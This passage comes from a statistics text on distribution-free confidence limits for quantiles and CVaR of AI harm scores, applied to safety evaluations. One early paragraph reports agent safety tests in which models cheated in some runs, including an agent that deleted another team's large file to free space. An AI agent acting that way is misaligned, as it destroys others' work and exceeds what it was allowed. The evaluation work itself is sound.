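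Prompts with different wording can still be dependent. If a program produces 10,000 prompts by rephrasing 50 requests, the number of independent units may be closer to 50, for which the half-width is 0.173. In a long conversation, the unit is the whole conversation. When red-teamers build each attack on the last, the unit is the whole campaign. An agent's run can leave files behind that affect the next run, so each run needs a clean copy of the environment.

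Agent tests often have very few independent units. The security company Gray Swan publishes its safety test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

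Running a variant five times shows how consistently a model cheats in it, but doesn't add scenarios. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of the tasks that agents might face, the half-width for the distribution of cheating rates would be 0.245. The band could not rule out that nearly a quarter of all such tasks have a higher cheating rate than the worst of the 25 scenarios. If scenarios in the same environment produce nearly the same behavior, n is closer to 11 and the half-width is 0.369.

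Another method could improve on DKW here, but no distribution-free 95 percent upper limit on the average cheating rate in new tasks can be lower than 11.3 percent, even if the model never cheats in the 25 sampled tasks. A model that always cheats in 11.3 percent of tasks and never in the rest would show no cheating in 5 percent of random samples of 25 tasks. If Gray Swan's interval has the usual 95 percent confidence, its upper end of 7.8 percent must either apply only to these 25 scenarios or depend on an assumption about how cheating varies between scenarios.

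The study by Kouremetis has many more runs in total, 1,518, each individually audited. They come from running 22 models once on each of 23 tasks under each of 3 versions of the instructions, so a band for one model under one version has n = 23 and a half-width of 0.255.

### These prompts or prompts like these

Gray Swan's researchers wrote their scenarios themselves rather than drawing them at random from a list of all possible agent tasks. Most benchmarks aren't random samples either. An evaluator can ask how a model behaves on these particular prompts or how it would behave on similar ones, and the two questions need different margins of error.

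Ye recommends the narrower question for reporting results on a published benchmark, for comparing two models on the same problems and for auditing a fixed collection. The broader question is appropriate when the problems represent a population of tasks. Suppose a model always solves half of a benchmark's problems and never solves the other half. Its score on these problems is always exactly 50 percent, with no sampling error, but it could score differently on another set of problems.

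Benchmarks can come close to this extreme. Ye fitted a distribution to real repeated runs, with 128 runs per problem. In that distribution, the median across several measures was that randomness within problems made up only about 6 percent of the variance that an i.i.d. formula assumes. The rest came from differences between problems, which matter only for the broader question.

Ye used simulations with 1,000 problems to estimate a smoothed version of the share of problems that a model can ever solve. Increasing the number of runs per problem from 32 to 512 reduced the median width of the interval for these problems from 0.149 to 0.032. The interval for the population included an added DKW margin to allow for the choice of problems, and its median width fell only from 0.246 to 0.128. That margin depends on the number of problems, so more runs can't shrink it.

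Without smoothing, there may be no useful upper limit even for the narrower question. A prompt that drew no harmful answer in 128 tries may still have a small chance of drawing one. The data can therefore set a lower limit on the share of prompts that can produce harm, but they can't rule out that nearly all of them can.

Fixing the prompts also breaks an assumption in Massart's proof of the DKW inequality, that all scores come from the same distribution. If the evaluator collects one response to each prompt on a fixed list, the scores are independent, but their distributions differ because some prompts are more dangerous than others. The target is then the average of those distributions, which is the distribution of scores for a prompt picked at random from the list. Ye has no proof that Massart's constant is valid in this case, although exact calculations for up to 10 prompts and simulations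 with 50 and 200 found no violation. Fixing the prompts removes a source of variation, so it would be surprising if the constant failed badly, but without a proof the band's coverage is not guaranteed.

Ye does prove a wider band. For n fixed prompts, its half-width is

4/√n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The second term comes from McDiarmid's inequality. Changing one prompt's score moves the empirical CDF by at most 1/n at any point, so the largest gap is unlikely to be much bigger than its average. The first term is an upper limit on that average. With 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.126 + 0.039 = 0.165, which is too wide to be informative about the worst 1 or even 10 percent of outcomes.

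An evaluator can get much tighter bounds by dividing δ among preset thresholds and using Hoeffding's inequality, which does not require identical distributions. A five-level scale like the one Angell and colleagues used has only four thresholds that matter, so the half-width for 1,000 prompts is 0.0468.

The same idea works for continuous scores. Some set of 299 cut points divides the average CDF into 300 steps of equal height. The evaluator doesn't know where these points are, but the argument only requires that they are fixed before the data are collected. Hoeffding's inequality, with δ divided by 299, limits the gap at every cut point to 0.0659. Between neighboring cut points the average CDF rises by at most 1/300, so the gap can grow by at most that much, which gives the whole band a half-width of 0.0693.

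In 1980, Bretagnolle extended the DKW inequality to independent samples that are not identically distributed, with a larger constant in front of the exponential. The larger constant widens the band only modestly. For 1,000 prompts, even a constant of 10 would give a one-sided half-width of 0.0515. This kind of inequality also suits an evaluator who tests a fixed number of prompts from each of several harm categories, because those scores are independent but have different distributions.

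The evaluator can also avoid the problem by drawing prompts from the list at random with replacement, instead of going down the list, and collecting a fresh response for each draw. The scores are then independent and all come from the same distribution, the average of the score distributions for the prompts on the list, so Massart's constant applies.

| Plan for a fixed list of 1,000 prompts (δ = 0.05) | Responses | Half-width | Proved? |
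|---|---|---|---|
| One response each, DKW with Massart's constant | 1,000 | 0.0387 | No |
| One response each, Hoeffding at four preset thresholds | 1,000 | 0.0468 | Yes |
| One response each, Hoeffding with 299 cut points | 1,000 | 0.0693 | Yes |
| One response each, Ye's band (covers both directions) | 1,000 | 0.165 | Yes |
| Random picks with replacement, DKW | 1,000 | 0.0387 | Yes |
| Random picks with replacement, DKW | 10,000 | 0.0122 | Yes |

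With 10,000 random picks, each prompt comes up about ten times, much as in the plan of ten responses per prompt. The half-width of 0.0122 is now correct, but only for these 1,000 prompts. If the list is itself a random sample from a larger pool and the evaluator wants a limit for that pool, there are still only 1,000 independent prompts. Using one response to each gives a half-width of 0.0387.

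## From the band to upper limits on quantiles and CVaR

An evaluator who has a valid band can compute upper limits on quantiles and CVaR from the band's lower edge, G, using only arithmetic. The figures below are based on the 10,000 example conversations, assumed to be independent, with δ = 0.05 and a one-sided half-width of ε = 0.01224.

### The quantile limit

Because F is nowhere below G, the score at which G reaches 1 − α is an upper limit on the quantile for a tail fraction α. That score is the smallest x for which

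Fn(x) − ε ≥ 1 − α

In the example, the lower edge of the band is above 0.95 at a score of 0, so the upper limit on the 95 percent quantile is 0. The lower edge first passes 0.98 at a score of 0.5, so the limit on the 98 percent quantile is 0.5. It does not rise above 0.9878 at any observed score, so the limit on the 99 percent quantile is M, the highest possible score, which is 1 here.

*Quantile Risk Control* gives the same rule for a sorted list. With the scores arranged from lowest to highest, the upper limit is the score in position n(1 − α + ε), rounded up. For the 95 percent quantile that is the 9,623rd score, which is 0, and for the 98 percent quantile it is the 9,923rd, which is 0.5. The 99 percent quantile would need the 10,023rd score, but there are only 10,000, so the limit is 1 regardless of the scores and gives no information about the system.

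Collecting more data doesn't always bring a quantile limit down to the true value. Budde and colleagues give the example of a quantity that equals 1 or 2 with equal probability. Its 50 percent quantile is 1, but F is exactly 0.5 there. A valid lower edge will therefore nearly always be slightly below 0.5, which makes the limit 2 however large the sample. The same would happen to the example system if exactly 99 percent of all its conversations scored 0.2 or less. In at least 95 percent of samples of any size, the limit on its 99 percent quantile would be above 0.2.

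### The CVaR limit

To find the upper limit on CVaR, the evaluator uses the worst distribution that the band allows. This distribution is G with a jump to 1 at the ceiling M. Relative to the sample, probability ε has moved from the lowest scores to M. In the example, 1.22 percent of the probability, equivalent to about 122 conversations, moves from a score of 0 to a score of 1.

If ε is smaller than α, the worst α share of this distribution has two parts:

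1. A share ε sits at the ceiling and adds εM to the total.
2. The remaining α − ε comes from the highest scores in the sample. It adds α − ε times their average, which is the sample's own CVaR for a tail fraction of α − ε.

Dividing the total by α gives the limit:

CVaR ≤ [ εM + (α − ε) × (average of the worst α − ε share of the sample) ] / α

If ε is at least α, the part at the ceiling fills the whole tail and the limit is M. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (Pariente and Indelman, 2025) derives this form for any two distributions whose CDFs differ by at most ε, then uses the DKW inequality to obtain ε.

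For the worst 5 percent, α − ε is 0.03776. The worst 3.776 percent of the sample contains all 300 conversations that scored above 0, plus some that scored 0. These scores contribute 0.0098 to the total and the ceiling contributes 0.0122, so the upper limit on CVaR is (0.0122 + 0.0098)/0.05 = 0.441.

| Summary | In the sample | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile | 0 | 0 |
| 98% quantile | 0.2 | 0.5 |
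| 99% quantile | 0.2 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.196 | 0.441 |
| CVaR, worst 2% | 0.39 | 0.846 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0.58 | 1 |

All six limits hold together with 95 percent confidence.

More than half of the 0.441 does not depend on the system's scores. If all 10,000 conversations had scored 0, the limit for the worst 5 percent would still be ε/α, or 0.245, and the limit for the worst 2 percent would be 0.612.

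G lies within the band, so the band alone cannot give a smaller upper limit. But G is an extremely implausible description of the system. If 1.22 percent of all conversations scored 1, the probability of finding none in a sample of 10,000 would be less than 1 in 10^53. Bands that narrow toward the tail exclude such distributions and give much smaller upper limits.

### The same limit from the sorted scores

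Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, had already derived this limit in another form. Call the sorted scores Z₁ to Zₙ and let Zₙ₊₁ be the ceiling M. Their limit is

M − (1/α) × Σ (Zᵢ₊₁ − Zᵢ) × max(0, i/n − ε − (1 − α))

The sum runs over all n scores. The formula starts from the assumption that the whole tail scores M and then subtracts whatever the band rules out. Between two neighboring scores there is a gap, Zᵢ₊₁ − Zᵢ. The last factor is the part of the worst α share that lies below the gap under G, and every outcome in that part falls short of M by at least the size of the gap. Most gaps are zero in the example because of ties, and only four count:

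| Gap | Size | Part of the worst 5% below the gap | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0078 | 0.0016 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0278 | 0.0083 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0358 | 0.0143 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.0378 | 0.0038 |

The products sum to 0.0280. Dividing by 0.05 gives 0.559, and 1 − 0.559 is again 0.441. Pariente and Indelman note that the two forms are equivalent, and when they computed both for seven test distributions, the results matched.

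Thomas and Learned-Miller compared their limit with an earlier one, which Brown published in 2007. For scores between a and b, Brown's limit is

sample CVaR + (b − a) × √( 5 ln(3/δ) / (αn) )

Thomas and Learned-Miller report that their upper limit was significantly tighter than Brown's in most of their experiments, but acknowledge that it can be looser. It is likely to be looser for harm scores. In the running example, Brown's formula gives 0.398 for the worst 5 percent and 0.710 for the worst 2 percent, compared with 0.441 and 0.846 from DKW. For the worst 1 percent, Brown's formula gives 1.03, which is no more useful than the ceiling.

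Brown's result formally requires a continuous F, but an evaluator could satisfy this by adding a tiny random number to each score, which removes ties and changes CVaR negligibly.

The tail fraction explains much of the difference. Brown's correction grows in proportion to 1/√α as the tail fraction shrinks, while the DKW correction can grow in proportion to 1/α. In full, the DKW correction is

(ε/α) × (M − average of the displaced scores)

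The probability at the ceiling pushes some scores out of the worst α share. The correction is small when these displaced scores are high. In the 5 percent example they are all 0, so the correction is as large as it can be. This will be common with harm scores, because most of them are 0. Pariente and Indelman report that Thomas and Learned-Miller used six beta distributions and a Laplace distribution in their tests. These distributions are smooth and don't have a large share of outcomes at a single lowest value.

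At δ = 0.05, the DKW correction is always smaller than Brown's for tail fractions above about 7.3 percent, whatever the sample size. For smaller tail fractions, which correction is smaller depends on the scores. An evaluator who plans to report a single CVaR for a small tail fraction could therefore get a tighter limit from Brown's formula, but has to choose it before seeing the data, because computing both limits and reporting the lower one could double the error probability.

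### Every weighted average of quantiles

Quantiles and CVaR belong to a larger family of risk measures that an evaluator can limit in the same way. *Quantile Risk Control* defines the family by a weighting function ψ(p), which is never negative and has a total weight of 1:

R(F) = ∫ ψ(p) F⁻¹(p) dp

Here p runs from 0 to 1, and F⁻¹(p) is the quantile at level p, so F⁻¹(0.99) is the 99 percent quantile. Weighting all levels equally gives the mean. Putting all the weight on one level gives a single quantile, and spreading it evenly over the levels from 1 − α to 1 gives CVaR.

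When the band holds, every quantile of F is at or below the same quantile of G. R multiplies each quantile by a nonnegative weight and adds up the results. This preserves the order, so R(F) is at most R(G) for any such weights.

This allows summaries that suit the question better than the standard ones. Suppose a regulator cares about the bad end of the distribution but has no reason to prefer the 95 percent quantile to the 99 percent one. The regulator can use the average of all the quantiles between those levels, which is 0.1 in the example sample and has an upper limit of 0.301 from the band. This limit is informative even though the limit on the 99 percent quantile alone is not. For the ordinary average, the band gives an upper limit of 0.0098 + 0.0122 = 0.022, the same as Hoeffding's inequality, because the displaced scores are all 0.

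A limit on one such average fails less often than the band does, since the band fails if F drops below G anywhere. *Quantile Risk Control* reports 1,000 random trials on each of two datasets, one of images and one of online comments. Each trial used 500 examples to draw a one-sided band based on the exact Kolmogorov–Smirnov value, which is almost the same as a DKW band. With δ = 0.05, the band failed in 3.1 and 2.8 percent of the trials, while the limit on the average of the quantiles from 60 to 90 percent never failed.

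The method works for any measure that can't fall when outcomes get worse. Budde and colleagues use it for averages of powers of a non-negative score, such as the average squared score. It doesn't work for the variance, which can fall when outcomes get worse. For example, a system that scores 0 half the time and 1 half the time has a variance of 0.25, while one that always scores 1 is worse but has a variance of 0. The variance of G is therefore not an upper limit on the variance of F.

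### Why CVaR requires a ceiling

Every CVaR limit above includes M, the ceiling on scores. An upper limit on CVaR always requires a ceiling because CVaR averages the scores in the tail, including any that the sample missed. A quantile limit depends on M only when the lower edge of the band never reaches the quantile's level.

Thomas and Learned-Miller's upper limit depends on the highest possible score but not the lowest, whereas Brown's formula requires both. Their published paper wrongly stated that the limit did not depend on the highest possible score. Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* after a reader, Joe Vincent, pointed out the error.

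Without further assumptions, no formula can give a meaningful upper limit on CVaR unless severity has a known maximum. Suppose severity has no maximum, and one conversation in a million causes harm with a score of 100 million, while all the others score between 0 and 1. A sample of 10,000 conversations would miss this failure 99 percent of the time, yet the failure adds 100 to the average score and 10,000 to the CVaR for the worst 1 percent. Making it ten times rarer and a hundred times worse would make it harder to find and multiply both figures by ten. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) uses the same construction to show that, without further assumptions, no amount of sampling can give a meaningful upper limit on an unbounded average. CVaR is an average over the tail, so the argument applies to it too.

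Bahadur and Savage proved the classical version of this result in 1956. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents it for quantities with no upper or lower bound. If a method gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the mean that are valid for every distribution with a finite mean, then its interval must contain any given number, however large, with probability at least 95 percent. Such a method therefore can't reliably return an interval of finite length.

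*Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that the restriction no longer applies if every distribution under consideration lies within a finite interval known in advance. For an upper limit on CVaR, knowing the upper end is enough. An evaluator could instead assume something about how quickly the tail thins out, but the limit would then no longer be distribution-free.

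Even with a known ceiling, a small sample can leave the limit on CVaR close to that ceiling. In one experiment in *Quantile Risk Control*, on recognizing objects in images, losses ranged from 0 to 1 and each sample had 500 images. The band had a half-width of about 0.096, wider than usual because it had to cover 500 candidate settings of the system at once. The limit on the 90 percent quantile averaged 0.287, against an actual value of 0.150. For CVaR over the worst 10 percent, the limit was 0.971, against an actual value of 0.228, because the band had placed nearly all of that 10 percent at the ceiling.

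### Limits for simulated systems

Budde and colleagues have built these calculations into MODES, a program that runs random simulations of formal models. It reports an estimate and a two-sided DKW interval for means, quantiles and CVaR, and can export the whole band. High values in these models are often rewards, so MODES defines CVaR as the average of the lowest outcomes rather than the highest. With this definition, the lower limit on CVaR requires a known minimum, but the upper limit does not require a known maximum.

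Budde and colleagues tested it on three models, looking at the 30 percent quantile and the average of the lowest 30 percent of outcomes.

| Model | Simulations | Mean | 30% quantile | CVaR, lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coupon | 100 | 13.11 (10.08 to ∞) | 10 (9 to 11) | 8.90 (4.56 to 10.14) |
| coupon | 1,000 | 12.90 (11.82 to ∞) | 10 (10 to 11) | 8.71 (7.28 to 9.21) |
| leader_sync | 100 | 1.17 (0.89 to ∞) | 1 (1 to 1) | 1.00 (0.55 to 1.00) |
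| embedded | 100 | 0.35 (none) | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.20) | none |
| embedded | 1,000 | 0.33 (none) | 0.17 (0.15 to 0.19) | none |

The coupon model has 17 billion states, but the width of a DKW band depends only on the number of simulations, so a hundred simulations are enough to give a usable interval for the quantile. The upper limit on the mean is infinite for some outcomes because MODES had no maximum for them.

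The leader_sync row can be checked by hand with the CVaR formula above, applied to the lower tail. With 100 simulations and δ = 0.05, the two-sided half-width is 0.136. The lowest 30% of outcomes in the sample all equal 1, and the floor is 0. Moving 0.136 of the probability to the floor leaves 0.164 of the lowest 0.30 at a value of 1, so the average over that tail is 0.164/0.30 ≈ 0.55, which is the lower limit in the table.

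For the embedded model, MODES could not establish any minimum, because the model stores its reward in a variable with no declared range. It still gave intervals for the quantile but declined to give any for the mean or CVaR. That is the right behavior for such a tool, and software for AI evaluation should do the same when nobody has specified a ceiling. (The published table does list CVaR estimates of 0.35 and 0.33 for this model, identical to the means. They must be mistakes, since the average of the lowest 30 percent of outcomes can't exceed the 30 percent quantile.)

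### Where a ceiling can come from

The highest score in the sample is not a valid ceiling. Using 0.9 instead of 1 in the running example would reduce the limit for the worst 5 percent from 0.441 to 0.416, but this assumes that no conversation could score 1, which the sample can't show.

Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, had to find ceilings for scores with no obvious maximum. They used language models to write heuristics, short decision rules for computing systems, such as how to pack virtual machines onto servers. They ran each new heuristic and an existing one on the same workloads, and the score was the new heuristic's cost minus the existing one's, so a positive score meant the new one was worse. They certified the new heuristic as an improvement if the DKW upper limit on CVaR for the worst 5 percent of differences was below zero. With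 about 28,000 workloads per problem and 99 percent confidence, they certified 24 of 35 heuristics.

ε was about 0.009 in these tests, so the ceiling made up 18 percent of the tail. For some problems, the new program also computed the old heuristic's solution and kept its own only if it was no worse. The difference could then never be positive, and the ceiling was 0. For a problem about where to place servers, two of the five programs did not make this comparison, so Karimi and colleagues worked out the largest cost that any solution could have. There were at most 70 sites, at least three of them had servers, and each of the other 67 could add at most 2,000 to the cost, which gives a ceiling of 134,000.

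Such a ceiling is correct but nearly useless. The limit would fall below zero only if the new heuristic beat the old one by about 29,700 on average across the worst 4.1 percent of the sample. Across all five programs, the average improvement over the worst 5 percent was 0.57 percent of the old heuristic's mean cost, or at most about 760. Three of the five server-placement programs received a certificate, almost certainly the three with a ceiling of 0. Karimi and colleagues list the need to derive ceilings by hand as a limitation of their method and acknowledge that the results can be overly conservative.

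The programs with a ceiling of 0 suggest enforcing a ceiling in AI systems instead of estimating it. If an agent can spend money only from an account that holds $500, no single run can spend more than $500. If a developer caps replies at 8,000 tokens, a score that counts tokens, like the one Eshra and colleagues used for runaway replies, has a ceiling of 8,000. An enforced ceiling is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it, and it covers only the kind of harm that the mechanism controls.

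### What a scale from 0 to 1 conceals

Most graders of harmful text use a scale with a maximum, so M = 1 is true by definition and the CVaR limit is valid. But the maximum applies to the score, not to the harm itself. A rubric might give 1 both to instructions that could injure one person and to instructions that could kill thousands, so we can conclude little about the number of people hurt from a limit of 0.441 on the average score.

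Converting the scores to money makes the problem easier to see. Suppose a score of 0.2 stands for a loss of $100, 0.5 for $1,000 and 0.9 for $10,000. The average loss in the worst 5 percent of the sample is then $600. The upper limit depends on what the worst possible conversation could cost:

| Largest possible loss | Upper limit on average loss, worst 5% |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | about $25,000 |
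| $1 million | about $245,000 |
| $1 billion | about $245 million |

The data are the same in every row and contribute $600 to each limit. The rest is the assumed maximum multiplied by ε/α. Scoring outcomes from 0 to 1 also requires an assumed maximum, but the assumption is harder to notice because it is part of the choice of scale, which places the worst conceivable outcome only 0.1 points above an answer that scored 0.9.

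An evaluator can keep the guarantee valid by stating that the average is capped. "If any loss above $1 million is counted as $1 million, the worst 5 percent of conversations lose at most $245,000 on average" is a valid claim even if some losses are far larger. A limit on the share of conversations above a given score needs no cap. For example, at most 1.22 percent of all conversations score above 0.9, however large their losses are.

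## How many samples the tail needs, and tighter bands

The DKW limits for the running example are weak in the tail because the band has the same half-width at every score, while the sampling error of the empirical CDF shrinks toward the ends of the distribution. Where the true CDF is F, the standard deviation of the empirical CDF is

√( F(1 − F) / n )

The table compares this with the one-sided half-width of 0.0122 for 10,000 conversations.

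| True CDF | Standard deviation of the empirical CDF | Half-width in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.0030 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0010 | 12 |
| 0.999 | 0.0003 | 39 |

The DKW band has the same half-width at every score. In the middle of the distribution, that half-width is 2.4 standard deviations of the empirical CDF, which is reasonable for a guarantee that covers every score at once. At the 0.999 quantile, it is wide enough to cover errors that would essentially never happen.

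Privacy auditors have the same problem when they test whether an attacker can tell which records a model was trained on, because the most informative attacks often have very few false alarms. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of putting confidence limits on an attacker's error rates. It finds DKW unusable when those rates are very low or very high, because its interval has the same width at every threshold.

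### The smallest useful sample

The empirical CDF equals 1 at the highest score in the sample, so the lower edge of a DKW band never rises above 1 − ε before the ceiling. The upper limit on the quantile for a tail fraction α can therefore be lower than the ceiling only if ε is at most α. Putting this into the formula for ε gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2α²)

A much simpler method needs far fewer conversations. The evaluator takes the highest score in the sample as the upper limit on the quantile. This limit is too low only if all n scores fall below the true quantile. Each score does so with probability at most 1 − α, so all of them do with probability at most (1 − α)ⁿ. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

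n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

| Tail fraction α | DKW, δ = 0.05 | Sample maximum, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 59 |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 | 299 |
| 0.001 | about 1.5 million | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | about 150 million | 29,956 |

The DKW requirement grows with 1/α² and the other requirement grows with about 1/α, so DKW needs roughly 1/(2α) times as many conversations. That is 50 times as many for the worst 1 percent and 5,000 times as many for the worst 0.01 percent.

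These are minimum sizes. With 299 conversations, the limit on the 99 percent quantile is the worst score among them, and if that score is 1, the evaluator has learned nothing about the quantile. With a larger sample, the evaluator can use a score lower in the sorted list as the limit.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on a failure rate when a test finds no failures. If the true rate is p, a test of n samples finds none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because ln(20) is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. We used it earlier to get the limit of 0.6 percent after an expert read 500 conversations and found none severe. For 99.9 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9.

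With 10,000 conversations and no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03 percent on the failure rate, while DKW gives 1.22 percent. The ratio between the two limits grows with the sample, because the rule-of-three limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the DKW limit only in proportion to 1/√n. OpenAI measured a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 replies for disallowed self-harm content from GPT-5.4. To show that a failure is rarer than that, an evaluator would need about 81,000 replies without a failure under the rule of three and about 1.1 billion under DKW.

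### Exact limits for the running example

When a test does find failures, the evaluator can use the binomial distribution directly, because the number of scores above a preset threshold is binomial whatever the shape of F. The exact upper limit, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, is the largest true share for which the probability of a count at or below the observed one is at least δ. In the running example, 20 of the 10,000 conversations scored above 0.5, which gives an upper limit of 0.29 percent. If that were the true share, the expected count would be 29, and the probability of seeing 20 or fewer would be 5 percent.

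Suppose the rubric allows only the scores 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. Then only four thresholds matter, and the evaluator knows them before the test. To keep the probability that any of the four limits fails to at most 0.05, the evaluator computes each with an error probability of 0.0125.

| Share of conversations above | In the sample | DKW limit | Exact limit, one threshold | Exact limits, all four together |
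|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 4.22% | 3.30% | 3.41% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 2.22% | 1.18% | 1.25% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.42% | 0.29% | 0.33% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 1.22% | 0.03% | 0.04% |

Covering all four thresholds loosens the bounds only slightly. To lower the DKW upper bound on the share of conversations above 0.5 to 0.29 percent, the evaluator would need about 1.8 million conversations with the same proportions.

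An exact limit on a quantile works in a similar way. By definition, at least 1 percent of all outcomes score at or above the true 99 percent quantile, so a sample of 10,000 should contain at least 100 such scores on average. The probability of 83 or fewer is at most 4.6 percent, but the probability of 84 or fewer can reach 5.7 percent. The evaluator can therefore leave out the 83 highest scores and use the next one as the limit. That score is in position 9,917 of the sorted list and equals 0.5. The DKW limit required the score in position 10,023, which does not exist in a sample of 10,000.

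| Quantile | In the sample | DKW limit | Exact limit | Position in the sorted list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 9,824 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 9,917 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 9,996 |
| 99.99% | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | none |

For the 99.99 percent quantile, 10,000 conversations are not enough for either method.

Each exact limit has 95 percent confidence only if the evaluator chose its threshold or tail fraction beforehand. Dorseuil and colleagues show that many privacy auditors instead tried several attack thresholds and reported the one that made the leak look largest, without any correction. The auditors' lower limits on the leak exceeded the theoretical maximum up to four times as often as the stated confidence allowed. Dorseuil and colleagues recomputed the limits with valid methods, which lowered them by 5 to 93 percent.

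### Tighter limits on CVaR

F can change only at the five scores in the rubric, so the four joint limits form a complete band. The evaluator can compute CVaR from it by adding up, for each gap between neighboring scores, the size of the gap times the limit on the share above it, with that share capped at α. For the worst 5 percent,

(0.2 × 0.03405 + 0.3 × 0.01247 + 0.4 × 0.00326 + 0.1 × 0.00044) / 0.05 = 0.238

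The DKW limit was 0.441. An evaluator who wants a single CVaR figure can do slightly better by turning the problem into one about an ordinary average. For any score c,

CVaR ≤ c + (1/α) × average of max(0, score − c)

This holds because the worst α share can't contain more excess over c than the whole distribution does. The two sides are equal when c is the true quantile. If the evaluator picks c before the test, any valid upper limit on the average excess gives a valid upper limit on CVaR. A poor choice of c makes that limit higher than necessary, but it remains valid.

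In *Exact, narrow and fast*, Abraham (2026) recommends an interval for the average based on a test that Gaffke proposed in 2005. To get an upper limit, the evaluator adds one imaginary observation at the ceiling to the n real ones, then averages all n + 1 values with random weights, where every set of nonnegative weights that adds up to 1 is equally likely. The upper limit is the 95th percentile of this random average. Abraham's software computes it without simulation in under a millisecond. For pass-or-fail scores, the limit equals the Clopper–Pearson limit.

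Gaffke conjectured that the test was valid, and Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026. In large samples, the interval is about as narrow as the usual one based on the normal distribution. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) proves that the interval's large-sample width is the best possible in three senses.

With small samples, an interval without a coverage guarantee can miss the true mean far more often than it should. Abraham computed the exact coverage of nine intervals for scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. With 30 observations, Gaffke's interval had an average width of 0.268 and always covered the true mean at least 95 percent of the time. An interval derived from the DKW band had a width of 0.426. Student's t, the standard textbook interval, was narrower at 0.251, but for some distributions it covered the true mean only 31 percent of the time. Such failures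 occur when nearly all outcomes have the same value, as is usual for harm scores.

The table compares the three approaches in the running example. In the Gaffke column, c is 0 for the worst 5 percent, 0.2 for the worst 2 percent and 0.5 for the worst 1 percent, assuming the evaluator wrote down these values before the test.

| CVaR | In the sample | DKW limit | From four exact limits | Gaffke, one figure only |
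|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Worst 2% | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Worst 1% | 0.58 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The column based on four exact limits is probably the most useful for an evaluator with a short rubric. Like the DKW figures, its figures all hold simultaneously with 95 percent confidence. They are only a little higher than Gaffke's, whose confidence level applies to each figure separately.

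### Bands that narrow toward the tail

A score that counts tokens or dollars can take thousands of values, and the evaluator may not know in advance which thresholds will matter. Dividing δ among all of them would be wasteful. Berk and Jones proposed a statistic in 1979 that leads to a better band, with a width that adapts to the position in the sorted list. The one-sided band takes five steps:

1. Sort the n scores. The true CDF at the i-th lowest score behaves like the i-th lowest of n uniform random numbers, which follows a known distribution, Beta(i, n − i + 1).
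2. Choose a small probability s. For each position i, find the number bᵢ that the i-th lowest uniform number falls below with probability s.
3. Adjust s until the probability that at least one of the n uniform numbers falls below its own bᵢ is exactly δ. This needs software, but the answer depends only on n and δ.
4. Draw the lower edge of the band at height bᵢ from the i-th score up to the next one, and at 1 from the ceiling upward.
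5. Read the quantile limits off this edge and compute CVaR from it, as with DKW.

DKW allows the same gap at every position, while Berk–Jones allows the same probability of error at each. The uniform numbers vary little near the top of the list, so bᵢ can be close to i/n there.

A conservative value of s is enough to show that the gain is large. Splitting δ equally among 10,000 positions would give s = 0.000005, which is always small enough. At the top position, b would then be 0.99878, so at most 0.12 percent of all conversations score above the highest score in the sample, a tenth of the DKW figure. The actual s is larger because errors at neighboring positions tend to occur together, so the actual limit is even lower.

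Most of these positions are irrelevant to an evaluator who cares only about the tail. *Quantile Risk Control* introduces a truncated form of the band that drops them. For the worst 1 percent, it keeps only the first position where b reaches 0.99 and the positions after it. Because the band has to hold at fewer positions, s can be larger and the band tighter. The starting position and s depend on each other, so the software searches for a consistent pair. A second form also drops the highest positions, for an evaluator interested in, say, the quantiles between 85 and 95 percent. In both forms, the evaluator has to choose the range before seeing the data.

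*Local Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz confidence bands* (Maillard, 2020) also restricts the guarantee to part of the distribution, but keeps the half-width constant there. Maillard, motivated mainly by CVaR, derives exact formulas for the largest gap within any chosen range of the CDF. For 10,000 conversations and the worst 1 percent, a large-sample approximation gives a half-width of about 0.002, a sixth of the usual one. In the running example, this would lower the limit on CVaR for the worst 1 percent from 1 to about 0.68. Most of the DKW band's excess width in the tail therefore comes from covering the middle of the distribution, which doesn't affect this CVaR.

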